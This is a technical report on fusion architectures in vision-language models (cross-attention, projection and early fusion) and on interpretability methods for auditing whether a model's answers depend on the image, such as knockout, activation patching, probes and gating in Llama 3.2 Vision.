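# Modality fusion architecture and where a model's use of visual evidence can be audited

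## How do images get into a language model?

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. A person can upload a photograph, a chart or a scanned form and ask a question about it, and the model answers in text. The answer can be plausible, or even right, without being based on the picture. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a blue orange. When asked what colour the orange is, a model may confidently answer "orange", because text about oranges makes that answer likely.

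An answer has *grounding* when it depends on the relevant content of the input, here usually an image. Answers alone are weak evidence of grounding, so researchers look for audit points, places inside the network where they can measure or change the flow of image information. The available audit points depend on how the image enters the network, and developers have designed this step in several different ways.

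### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all of these systems use a transformer, a neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

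Each position has one running vector all the way up the stack, the *residual stream*. Layers do not replace this vector but add to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, write the feed-forward step for position *i* as

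$$h_i' = h_i + F(N(h_i))$$

where *h* is the running vector, *N* a rescaling and *F* the feed-forward network. Attention adds its output in the same way. Since the feed-forward network never mixes positions, anything that the last position holds about a picture at some other position must have come through attention.

Attention works with three vectors per position, each the product of the running vector and a learned matrix: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every available position *j* and turns the scores into weights by a function called softmax:

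$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the running vector at position *i*.

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 lowers the first weight to 0.40, even though the first position's score is still 2. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel, each called a *head* and each with its own matrices.

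Text models also have a *causal mask*, which sets the weight of later positions to zero so a token can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Developers often relax the mask for images. In Brown and colleagues' models, the parts of one image attend to each other in both directions, while the mask still applies to text.

### From pixels to vectors

An image has no ready-made units like words, so software has to divide it up before a language model can use it. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) includes an example with a histogram of taxi rides and the question of which distance customers travelled most. The software resizes the chart and divides it into square patches. At the training settings of Brown and colleagues, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each represented as a list of 588 colour values. Doubling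 the image's side length gives 1,024 patches, which matters for charts because their axis labels are small.

In most systems the patches then go through a *vision encoder*. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on such systems, treats the encoder as one of three building blocks, along with the language model and the mechanism that connects them. The encoder is usually a transformer without a causal mask, and it returns a sequence of feature vectors that reflect each patch and its surroundings. Many developers start from an existing encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which were trained to match images with their captions.

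*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) points out that an encoder of this kind computes the same features whatever the user asks. It may therefore miss a detail needed to answer the question. If the encoder loses the label under the tallest bar in a chart, no measurement inside the language model will find it.

### The cross-attention design

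DeepMind's Flamingo introduced this design in 2022. Its developers took a trained language model, froze its weights, and inserted new attention layers among the existing ones. Laurençon and colleagues describe the usual spacing as one new block after every four existing ones, which increases the language model's parameter count by about a quarter.

The encoder turns the taxi chart into features, which stay outside the text sequence. Only the question enters the language model, so the computation before the first inserted layer is the same as it would be without an image. In the inserted layer, each text position supplies a query from its residual stream, the keys and values come from the image features, and the softmax runs over those features alone. The layer adds the result, which Flamingo first scales by a learned gate, to the text position's residual stream, so the position of the word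 "distance" may now carry information about the tall bar.

The ordinary layers that follow can pass this information to later text positions, including the last one, where the model produces its answer. The next inserted layer then reads the same image features again. In a 32-layer language model, this would happen eight times. Each inserted layer has its own matrices and so can extract something different, but the image features never change, because the language model has no positions for them and writes nothing to them.

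Idefics1 and OpenFlamingo are open replications of Flamingo, and Meta used the same design for Llama 3.2 Vision, the vision models in its Llama 3 family. The design is now uncommon. Laurençon and colleagues reported in 2024 that most recent models put the image into the text sequence instead.

### The projection design

Here too the chart first goes through a vision encoder. A small network, the projector, then converts the encoder's features into vectors of the same length as the language model's text token vectors. The software places these image tokens in the sequence, typically before the question, and the language model then runs as it would on a longer text.

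Projectors vary in design. LLaVA, an early and much-studied open model, began with a single linear layer. InternVL merges neighbouring features before projecting them, which cuts their number to a quarter. Idefics2 compresses an image to as few as 64 tokens, with little loss in performance except on tasks that require reading a lot of text. After such compression, an image token may not correspond to a single patch. Idefics2 and the first Qwen-VL compress images with a cross-attention module, but both still count as projection designs because that module sits in front of the language model rather than among its layers.

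The language model processes image tokens the same way it processes text tokens. At every layer, it computes a query, key and value for each token and updates the token's vector. After ten layers, the vector at the position of the tall bar differs from the one the projector produced. With a causal mask, that vector can contain information from the question only if the question comes before the image.

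Text and image tokens also share one softmax, so giving more weight to the chart leaves less for the words. Hoche and colleagues use the share of attention that falls on image tokens as one measure of how much a generated token relies on the picture. This share can be anything between zero and one in a projection design, but in the inserted layers of a cross-attention design it is always one, whatever the picture contains, because those layers attend only to image tokens.

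Image information can also travel by many more routes than in Flamingo. The last position can draw on the tall bar's token directly, or it can draw on the word "distance" after that word has drawn on the token at an earlier layer. The information can also move from one image token to another first.

Most current open models whose developers describe the design take this route. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that consists of an encoder, a projector and a language model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also inserts the output of a vision encoder into the text stream, as do all but one of Google's Gemma 4 models.

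Some of these models don't apply a softmax over all tokens in every layer. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a report on search models built from Qwen3.5, only one in four of that language model's layers uses full attention. The others use linear attention, which carries a running summary of the sequence instead of computing softmax weights over all earlier tokens. In the 24-layer version, image and text tokens therefore share a softmax in only six layers. Gemma 4 has four or five layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens for each layer that attends to the whole sequence (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*), so a word far from the image can attend to it directly only in the whole-sequence layers.

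A hybrid approach called *multi-depth injection* feeds image features in at the input and then adds more at deeper layers of the language model. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL does this with a method called DeepStack, while Qwen3.5 dropped the repeated injection.

### The early-fusion design

Both designs described so far typically start with a language model trained only on text. In an early-fusion design, developers instead train one transformer on image and text tokens together from the start. The image tokens can take either of two forms.

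Meta's Chameleon uses discrete tokens. A separate network, the image tokenizer, turns the taxi chart into a string of code numbers by replacing each piece with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The transformer then looks up a vector for each code, as it does for a word. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes Chameleon as working without separate encoders. This is not quite accurate, since the tokenizer is also a trained network, and rounding to the nearest code discards information before the image reaches the transformer. Emu3 and its successor Emu3.5 also use discrete tokens.

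Continuous image tokens are not converted to discrete codes. The 12B model is the only one in the Gemma 4 family without a vision encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns the 6,912 colour values of each patch into a token with one large matrix multiplication. It also adds information about the patch's position in the image. This step has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder it replaces. The Gemma Team trained the model from scratch with this design.

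Once the chart is in the sequence, the model processes it as a projection design does. Image and text tokens share one sequence and one softmax, and every layer updates them. The training differs in that it never included a text-only stage. Where there is no encoder, the shared layers also have to do the encoder's work.

Leaving out the encoder does not by itself make a design early-fusion. Brown and colleagues, for example, fed raw image patches into a language model already trained on a trillion tokens of text. Developers also switch approaches between models. Brown and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as "encoder-free", but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder with 292 million parameters.

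### One name for several things

Researchers use fusion terms inconsistently. Dong and Crisan call LLaVA an "early fusion" model, as do Hoche and colleagues. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call it a "late-fusion" model and reserve "early-fusion" for models like Chameleon. An older scheme, by Shakti N. (2024) in *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures*, puts both kinds under early fusion because in both the image enters at the input.

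| Work | Image tokens from an encoder, as in LLaVA | Separate cross-attention layers, as in Flamingo | One model trained on both from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurençon and colleagues | self-attention architecture | cross-attention architecture | no name |
| Dong and Crisan | early fusion | deep fusion | no name |
| Hoche and colleagues | early fusion | late fusion | native fusion |
| An and colleagues | late-fusion, or mid-fusion for newer models | mid-fusion, by their definition | early-fusion |
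| Shakti N. | early fusion | deep fusion | early fusion |

The *Kimi K2.5* report uses "early fusion" in yet another sense, to mean that the developers mixed images into the training data early in training instead of late. This usage doesn't specify where in the network the image enters.

The term "native" is also used inconsistently. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* applies it to the whole model family, including models with frozen encoders. Kimi K2.5 is also called "native", although it builds on a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. An and colleagues define "mid-fusion" native models as those that inject features into intermediate layers, but they include Kimi K2.5, whose image features enter at the input, as LLaVA's do. Their scheme seems to separate Kimi K2.5 from LLaVA by the amount of joint training.

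The rest of this report uses "early fusion" only for a transformer trained on image and text tokens together from the start. LLaVA, InternVL and similar models are projection designs, and Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision are cross-attention designs. The terms "native", "late fusion" and "deep fusion" are no longer used.

Some recent models fall between the terms. According to the model page *MoonViT V2*, Kimi K3's encoder started from random weights and was trained jointly with the language model, yet a projector connects the two. Qwen3.5 was also trained on interleaved text, images and video, and has an encoder in front of the language model. Such models belong with the projection designs in terms of where image information can flow, but their training history has to be stated separately.

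### Why comparisons between models are rarely clean

If blocking some connection lowers LLaVA's performance but not Chameleon's, the cause could be the fusion design or any of the models' many other differences: the language model, the data, the image encoder or tokenizer, the order of training, and what they can produce. Chameleon generates images as well as text. An and colleagues rightly treat image generation as a separate question from fusion, but it also affects the network's internal states. A model that generates images has to learn to predict image tokens. When training doesn't penalize errors at the image positions, as in the models of Brown and colleagues, it shapes the states there only by how much they help predict the text that follows.

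Training history has measurable effects even when the architecture is fixed. The Kimi Team compared three schedules with the same total number of image and text tokens. Images made up 10% of the data from the start in the first schedule, 20% from the halfway point in the second, and 50% over the final fifth of training in the third. Scores for reading text in images were 65.7, 64.1 and 61.5, respectively. These differences are modest, and the mixing ratio changed along with the timing, but someone comparing two published models would have attributed them to other differences between the models. Hoche and colleagues, who compared internal states with and without the image, also found that the extent of visual processing depends on both training setup and architecture.

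Brown and colleagues make the most careful attempt to separate these factors. They argue that the usual encoder combines three things: visual knowledge from its own earlier training, parameters that only image tokens use, and the placement of those parameters before the fusion boundary, their term for the first layer in which image and text can interact. So they trained every part of every model themselves, on the same data, and counted the computation of all stages against one budget. Counting every stage matters because encoder training can be extensive. SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image-text pairs before it was connected to any language model.

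The researchers also found that in a 28-layer language model with no encoder, the image tokens kept changing through layers 4 to 13. When they gave image tokens their own extra parameters in the first eight layers, most of the change happened there and little afterwards. An auditor who looked at layer 10 would therefore find the first model in the middle of its visual processing and the second past most of it, even though both feed image tokens into the same kind of shared sequence.

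None of their main recipes uses separate cross-attention layers, so the study doesn't show how the cross-attention design compares under equal training. Laurençon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared the two designs using the same language model and encoder. Which design did better depended on whether those two components stayed frozen.

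## What would show that an answer depends on the image?

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a blue orange and a question about its colour, and answers "blue". The image is probably the reason for the answer. But "the answer depends on the image" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

### Four separate claims

For this question, the relevant content of the image is the colour of the fruit. A model that answers "blue" for every picture of fruit lacks grounding, and so does a model whose answer changes with the tablecloth. An audit is a test of grounding at a stated place in the network, on a stated set of images and questions, with a possible outcome that would count against it. An audit can address any of four claims:

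1. The image changes the output. With the same question and a different image, the model gives a different answer, or the same answer with a different probability.
2. Information from the image is present inside the network. The colour of the orange can be read off the internal states at some layer and position.
3. A given path is necessary. Without certain connections, the model no longer gets the answer right.
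4. A given path was used in the normal run. When nobody interfered, the information behind "blue" travelled along those connections.

If two images give different outputs for the same question, some path in the model must have carried the difference, but the comparison doesn't identify which one. A vector can contain an object's colour without any later layer using it, so showing that the colour is present is weaker than showing that it is used. A path that is used may still not be necessary, since the model may have a second path that would have produced the same answer. A path can also be necessary without carrying the colour, if blocking it disrupts the model so much that it stops giving sensible answers.

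| Test | What the researcher does | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or swapping the image | changes the input and compares the outputs | the image changes the output |
| Attention map | records attention weights | none on its own |
| Linear probe | trains a classifier on internal states | information is present |
| Attention knockout | blocks chosen connections | a path is necessary |
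| Activation patching | replaces states with those from another image | a path was used |

### Removing or swapping the image

The simplest test is to withhold the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this on six benchmarks with four frontier models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat both the frontier models and radiologists on the held-out questions. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model's answers depend on the images.

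The test works better on questions that text alone cannot answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of one set of questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. A gap that large establishes that the image changes the output, but its exact size depends partly on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was left to assume there was an image.

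Such scores describe a set of questions rather than a single answer. If a model answers "orange" both with and without a photograph of an ordinary orange, it may have ignored the photograph or read the colour from it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) accept that the output alone cannot show which happened, and treat matching answers only as a proxy for an ungrounded answer.

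Removing the whole image also can't show which part of its content matters. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Without the picture, accuracy fell to near chance. But when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene was enough. Covering the object often shrank the margin log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no) without changing the answer, so comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing answers.

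Comparing several replacement images can show more precisely what an answer depends on. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) had models choose driving actions from 144 simulator frames. They then repeated each request with the same frame, a grey image, random pixels, a different frame, no image and a mirrored frame. MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose "slow" for 142 of the real frames and "stop" whenever the image was grey, random or missing. Its output depended on the image, but only on whether there was a road scene. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better, stopping when the car ahead was close, but it never swapped left for right in 50 attempts with mirrored frames.

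The repeated frame is the control that researchers most easily leave out. Kimi K3 gave a different answer 77% of the time when it received the grey image and 79% of the time when it received the identical frame again. Under that experiment's settings, the apparent effect of the image was no larger than the model's own randomness, although the 77% alone would suggest strong dependence.

### Attention maps

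An attention map shows the weights that a position gives to the image tokens, usually as a heat map over the picture. A bright patch may contribute little to the answer, because the layer multiplies each weight by the token's value vector before adding the result to the residual stream. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of size 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of size 2 contributes 0.4. Later layers may also not use that contribution, or may cancel it.

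Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output well before image models became common. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights in text classifiers with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on the change in output after deleting the word. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, the weights often failed to correlate with the gradient measure, and quite different weights could give the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) concluded that attention noisily predicts importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". The review also cites a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation in general and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

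Those classifiers had a single attention mechanism, so the results might not carry over to transformers with hundreds of heads. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested ten projection models by having them name the main object in a picture. They disabled many different groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the answer. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with the weight it gave to the image. For individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between weight and contribution was 0.70, so weights can help identify tokens that may matter to the answer. However, many tokens with large weights contributed little. Some of these were attention sinks, which draw weight without carrying relevant information.

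### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states of a model whose own weights stay fixed. For a state vector *h*, a yes-or-no probe computes

$$p(\text{blue} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where the researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts the colour on new images better than chance, the states contain information about the colour. If it fails, the information may be missing, or present in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

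A successful probe is evidence only that information is present in a model's states, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's task did not require. The same could happen with images, because an encoder produces features for a tablecloth whether or not anyone asks about it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a test for use in which the researcher shows that the information is present, removes it, checks that performance falls by more than it does after removing an equal amount of random information, and then restores the information to see whether performance recovers. Without the random control, the drop could be due to general damage to the states.

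### Attention knockout

Since attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, a researcher can block a route by changing the attention mask. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the method for text models. The mask *M* is a number added to each attention score before the softmax:

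$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

To stop position *i* from attending to position *j*, the researcher sets $M_{ij} = -\infty$, which makes the attention weight between them exactly zero. The other weights increase so that the total is still 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a knockout of the first position raises the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. So in a model where image and text share a softmax, blocking the image also increases the weight each position gives to the text.

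The usual measure is how much accuracy falls after an intervention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express this as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance with the intervention to normal performance. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.25. They recommend comparing it with the score for the same number of randomly chosen components.

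A large drop in performance after a path is blocked is evidence that the path is necessary in that setting. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* that zero loss doesn't show that the image information is unused, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others and other paths can compensate. Some models have a fallback path that they use only after a block. Redundancy can also hide a component's contribution. When Kim and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, although the heads together carried the information.

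Knockout blocks all content along a connection. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) describes a narrower test of necessity, which replaces the internal states of one object's image tokens with the average state of all image tokens in the picture. This removes the object but keeps the general character of the scene, so the drop in the correct answer's log-probability reflects the loss of that object. The average is also closer than a vector of zeros to the states that later layers normally receive.

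### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal states in one run with states saved from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might use a photograph of an orange and a copy in which only the colour has changed to blue. The researcher runs the model on the blue version with the question "What colour is the fruit?" and saves the states. The researcher then runs the model on the original with the same question, overwrites the states at chosen positions in one layer with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally.

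Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{original, patched}) - P(\text{blue} \mid \text{original})}{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{changed}) - P(\text{blue} \mid \text{original})}$$

Suppose the probability of "blue" is 0.05 on the original image, 0.85 on the changed image and 0.65 after patching. Then

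$$R = \frac{0.65 - 0.05}{0.85 - 0.05} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The patch has moved the answer three quarters of the way to the model's answer for the blue orange, but this doesn't mean that the patched positions hold three quarters of the information. The score also depends on the scale used. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probabilities and logit differences (differences between the raw scores of two answers) gave different results for which positions matter. If "blue" and "orange" are the only possible answers and patching raises "blue" to 0.20, the score is 0.19 in probabilities but 0.33 in logit differences.

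Barez and colleagues warn that such scores can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the two images give nearly the same probability and the denominator is close to zero. Salazar and colleagues avoid most of this by keeping only pairs where the model answers both images correctly, and they clip the remaining scores to between 0 and 1. But clipping makes a patch that pushes the answer in the wrong direction look the same as a patch with no effect.

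Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of image pair determines what the test can find. A pair that differs only in colour can locate colour information, but not the information that identifies the object as a fruit. Replacing the second photograph with noise changes everything at once and may push the model into states it never normally enters.

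Salazar and colleagues argue that knockout shows what a model could do without a path, while patching shows which paths it does use. Patching leaves all other paths open and still carrying the original image, so if the answer changes to "blue" anyway, the model relied on the patched states over the others. This is good evidence of use, though not direct observation, because a run that mixes parts of two images is not a normal run, just as a knockout run is not.

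Heimersheim and Nanda also show why one intervention is seldom enough. Suppose a late component produces "blue" only if two earlier components, A and B, both carry blue. Patching only one of them has no effect, although the model uses both. Disabling either one breaks the answer. If instead A or B is enough by itself, patching either one restores "blue", and disabling only one does no harm. So neither a low restoration score nor a small knockout loss rules out that the model uses a component.

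How informative a patch is also depends on its position. In a projection design, patching all image tokens before the first layer is the same as swapping the picture, and patching the last position after the final layer always gives a score of 1, because the output depends on nothing else. The informative patches lie between these two points, but a patched state still affects every later component that uses it, so the result doesn't isolate one path. Path patching lets the new state reach only one chosen component, and is the closest test of whether a particular connection was used.

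Patching can also show when a model uses the image. Partway through a written answer to a counting question, Osaka and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values of the image tokens with those from another image. If they made the swap before the model had written down the colours it needed, the final count shifted towards the one for the other image. Swapping them later had a smaller effect, presumably because the model could then rely on its own text.

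### Cuts

We learn little from blocking some connections if the information can reach the output through others. A *cut* is a set of connections whose removal leaves no path from the image to the output.

Consider a toy model with two layers, one attention head per layer, four image tokens and three text tokens, in that order. The model reads its answer off the last text token. In each layer, each of the three text tokens can attend to each of the four image tokens, which makes 12 text-to-image connections per layer and 24 in all. With all 24 gone, the image tokens can still exchange information with each other, but none of it reaches the text. (Strictly, 16 would do. The first two text tokens have eight of these connections in the second layer, and no later layer reads the result.)

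If the image instead enters through a single cross-attention layer placed before the two ordinary layers, it enters through only 3 × 4 = 12 connections. A second inserted layer would bring the number back to 24 but keep the design's main advantage, which is that the inserted layers only bring in the image. A researcher can set their output to zero without changing the ordinary layers' masks, whereas in the first model each knockout also changes how the text tokens weight each other.

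Real projection models also have an end-of-image token that marks where the picture stops and the text begins. We add one between the image and text tokens of the first toy model and sever the same 24 connections. Every image token carries the number 1 if the orange is blue and 0 otherwise, all other tokens start at 0, and attention spreads evenly over the available tokens.

In the first layer, the end-of-image token attends to the four image tokens and itself, and receives 4/5 = 0.8 for the blue orange. In the second layer, the last text token attends to the end-of-image token and the three text tokens. It receives 0.8/4 = 0.2 for the blue orange and 0 for the ordinary one. The answer can therefore depend on the colour even though no text token attended to an image token.

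Blocking the end-of-image token's own four connections to the image in both layers closes the gap and brings the total to 32 blocked connections. Blocking the three text tokens from reading the end-of-image token also closes it, with a total of 30, but removes anything else that token contributes. Beyond this toy example, Salazar and colleagues left special tokens out of the sets they blocked, and they name these tokens as a possible route for the information that got through. Earlier turns of a conversation can also leak image information. Osaka and colleagues let the model process an earlier turn with full access to the image, then deliberately left that information in place by blocking only the current question.

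### Comparing audit points

Audit points differ in four properties that matter for a check on grounding.

Completeness means that no image information bypasses the point. (Kim and colleagues and Barez and colleagues use the word differently, for how fully a set of components explains a behaviour.) A strict test is to swap one image for another of the same size after the cut. If the cut is complete, the output probabilities can't change, apart from rounding. Accuracy at chance level is weaker evidence, because a small leak may shift probabilities without changing many answers.

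Size is the number of connections or values someone has to control or inspect. With 256 image tokens, a 20-token question and 32 layers, a projection design has 163,840 text-to-image connections per head. A cross-attention design with eight inserted layers has 40,960, which is still too many to examine by hand.

Readability is how well a person or a probe can tell what information passes through the point. A vector there may mix the colour of the orange with its position, the wording of the question and much else.

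The remaining property is control, meaning that an intervention at the point changes the answer as predicted. If the patched states come from a picture of a blue orange, the answer should become "blue", not just something other than "orange". Answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. Barez and colleagues measure this with a specificity score, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If a patch shifts the colour answer by 0.60 and the answers to two unrelated questions by 0.20 each, its specificity is 0.6.

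These properties are in tension. In a plain projection design, the vision encoder's output is complete, because everything the language model receives from the image passes through it, but it is large, and the language model has not yet used any of it. The final vector at the last position is also complete and much smaller, but by then image and text have merged, and removing the vector would remove the answer along with the evidence.

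## What can be checked at cross-attention layers?

In the cross-attention design, image features enter the language model only through the inserted layers, so closing these layers guarantees that no image information reaches the output. Cutting off the image is much harder in a projection design, where a researcher has to block connections in every layer of the language model, including those of special tokens such as the end-of-image token. Even with cross-attention, it is harder to find out what image information the model uses when the inserted layers are open than to cut the image off.

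### How the gates work

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, put gates in each inserted block so that training could start from an intact language model. Let *y* be the running vector of a text token and *X* the image features. The block computes

$$y' = y + \tanh(g_a)\,A(y, X)$$

$$y'' = y' + \tanh(g_f)\,F(y')$$

where *A* is cross-attention, *F* is a feed-forward network, and $g_a$ and $g_f$ are single learned numbers. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) = 0. Both gates start at zero, so the untrained block adds nothing and the model gives the same output as the original language model. Training then moves the gates away from zero.

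If a researcher sets $g_a$ back to zero in every block, the output can't depend on the image. The text states entering the first block depend only on the text. In that block *y′* equals *y*, so the feed-forward network receives nothing from the image, and the ordinary layers that follow never receive *X* directly. The same is true of every later block. Any image information that affects the output must therefore pass through the inserted cross-attention layers.

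A researcher can make the cut without closing the feed-forward gates. If those gates stay open, the added feed-forward networks keep changing the text states, although they learned to do so when those states contained image information. If the researcher closes them too, Flamingo becomes the original language model again, because its developers froze that model's weights.

This guarantee requires closing the gates from the first token. If a researcher closes them halfway through an answer, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens may still contain image information, and the text written so far may describe the picture. The prompt may also reveal that there is a picture. Llama 3.2 Vision, for instance, marks an image's position in the text with a placeholder token, but this token is the same for every picture, so it can't reveal what the picture shows.

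A gate's value, like an attention weight, is a poor measure of contribution because it multiplies a vector that may be long or short. The gate also has the same value for every question, so it can't show whether the model used the image for a particular answer.

Closing all the gates is nearly the same as not providing an image. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a switch in its Llama 3.2 Vision code that skips the inserted layers entirely. If using the switch changes the answer, the image affected the output, but withholding the image would have shown that too. The inserted layers are more useful for narrower tests, in which a researcher closes only some of the gates or closes them only for some text tokens.

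### The layers in Llama 3.2 Vision

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, describes Llama 3.2 Vision in its *Mllama* documentation as the text model Llama 3.1 plus a separately trained adapter made of cross-attention layers. The configuration files on Hugging Face for the 11B and 90B models list where these layers are.

| | 11B model | 90B model |
|---|---|---|
| All layers in the language model | 40 | 100 |
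| Cross-attention layers | 8 | 20 |
| Their positions, counting from 0 | 3, 8, 13, … 38 | 3, 8, 13, … 98 |
| Ordinary layers before the first one | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary layers after the first one | 29 | 77 |

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, but in these files the first one comes after only three. The vLLM code shows the same two gates per inserted layer as in Flamingo. Setting the attention gate to zero in every inserted layer cuts off the image, which takes eight numbers in the 11B model and twenty in the 90B model.

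The number of connections behind those gates is much larger. The 11B model represents a small image with 1,601 feature vectors and a large one with up to 6,404. For a 20-token question about a small image, the eight layers contain 256,160 text-to-image connections per head. The feature vectors are also more complex than a row of patches. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of how models read charts, reports that each vector combines the outputs of several vision encoder layers.

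The model's software includes a finer control than the gates. It divides a large image into up to four tiles, and a mask specifies which tiles each text token can attend to. A researcher could use the mask to hide the image from the last token while leaving it visible to the words of the question. If the answer were still correct, the last token could have obtained the information from those words. Hiding a single tile is harder to interpret, because it raises the attention weights on the others.

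### After the first cross-attention layer

Closing the gates at all eight cross-attention layers blocks all visual information, but closing only some of them does not. If layer 3 adds the information "blue" to the state at the word "colour", and an ordinary layer then copies it to the last position, closing the gate at layer 8 doesn't remove it. Closing only the gate at layer 3 may not change the answer either, because layer 8 can read the same image features again.

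At layer 8, the queries come from text states that may already contain image information, so the first reading of the image can affect which features the second one retrieves. The ordinary layers in between mix image information with the wording of the question and facts learned from text. In the 11B model, 29 ordinary layers can do this, and they are no easier to follow than those of a projection model.

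Closing the gates on groups of cross-attention layers gives some idea of which layers supply useful visual information. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that the 90B model maintained its overall performance with only the cross-attention layers between positions 10 and 65. This narrows down which layers matter, but it doesn't show what information they passed on or how later layers used it.

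In Flamingo, image information can reach a text token through earlier text. When a prompt contains several images, each text token can cross-attend only to the most recent image before it. Suppose a user shows an orange, writes a sentence about it, shows a lemon, and then asks about the first fruit. The question's tokens cannot attend to the orange at any of the inserted cross-attention layers, so a map of their cross-attention would show only the lemon. The model can still answer correctly because the sentence in between could attend to the orange, and the question can attend to that sentence.

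With this indirect route, Flamingo benefited from up to 32 example images or videos in the prompt, even though Alayrac and colleagues trained it on sequences of at most five images. They also report that this route worked better than letting the text attend directly to all earlier images.

### What ordinary attention lacks

It might seem that only the cross-attention design allows a researcher to separate the image's contribution from the text's. Ordinary attention allows this too. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how projection models count objects, gives the standard formula, in which each head takes a weighted sum of value vectors over all earlier tokens. A researcher can split that sum into two parts:

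$$o_i = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The first part is exactly what the head takes directly from the image tokens. Kim and colleagues intervene on it in projection models by replacing a single head's image keys and values with baseline ones. The softmax still includes the replacements, so they can keep some of the attention weight that would all move to the text if the image tokens were removed.

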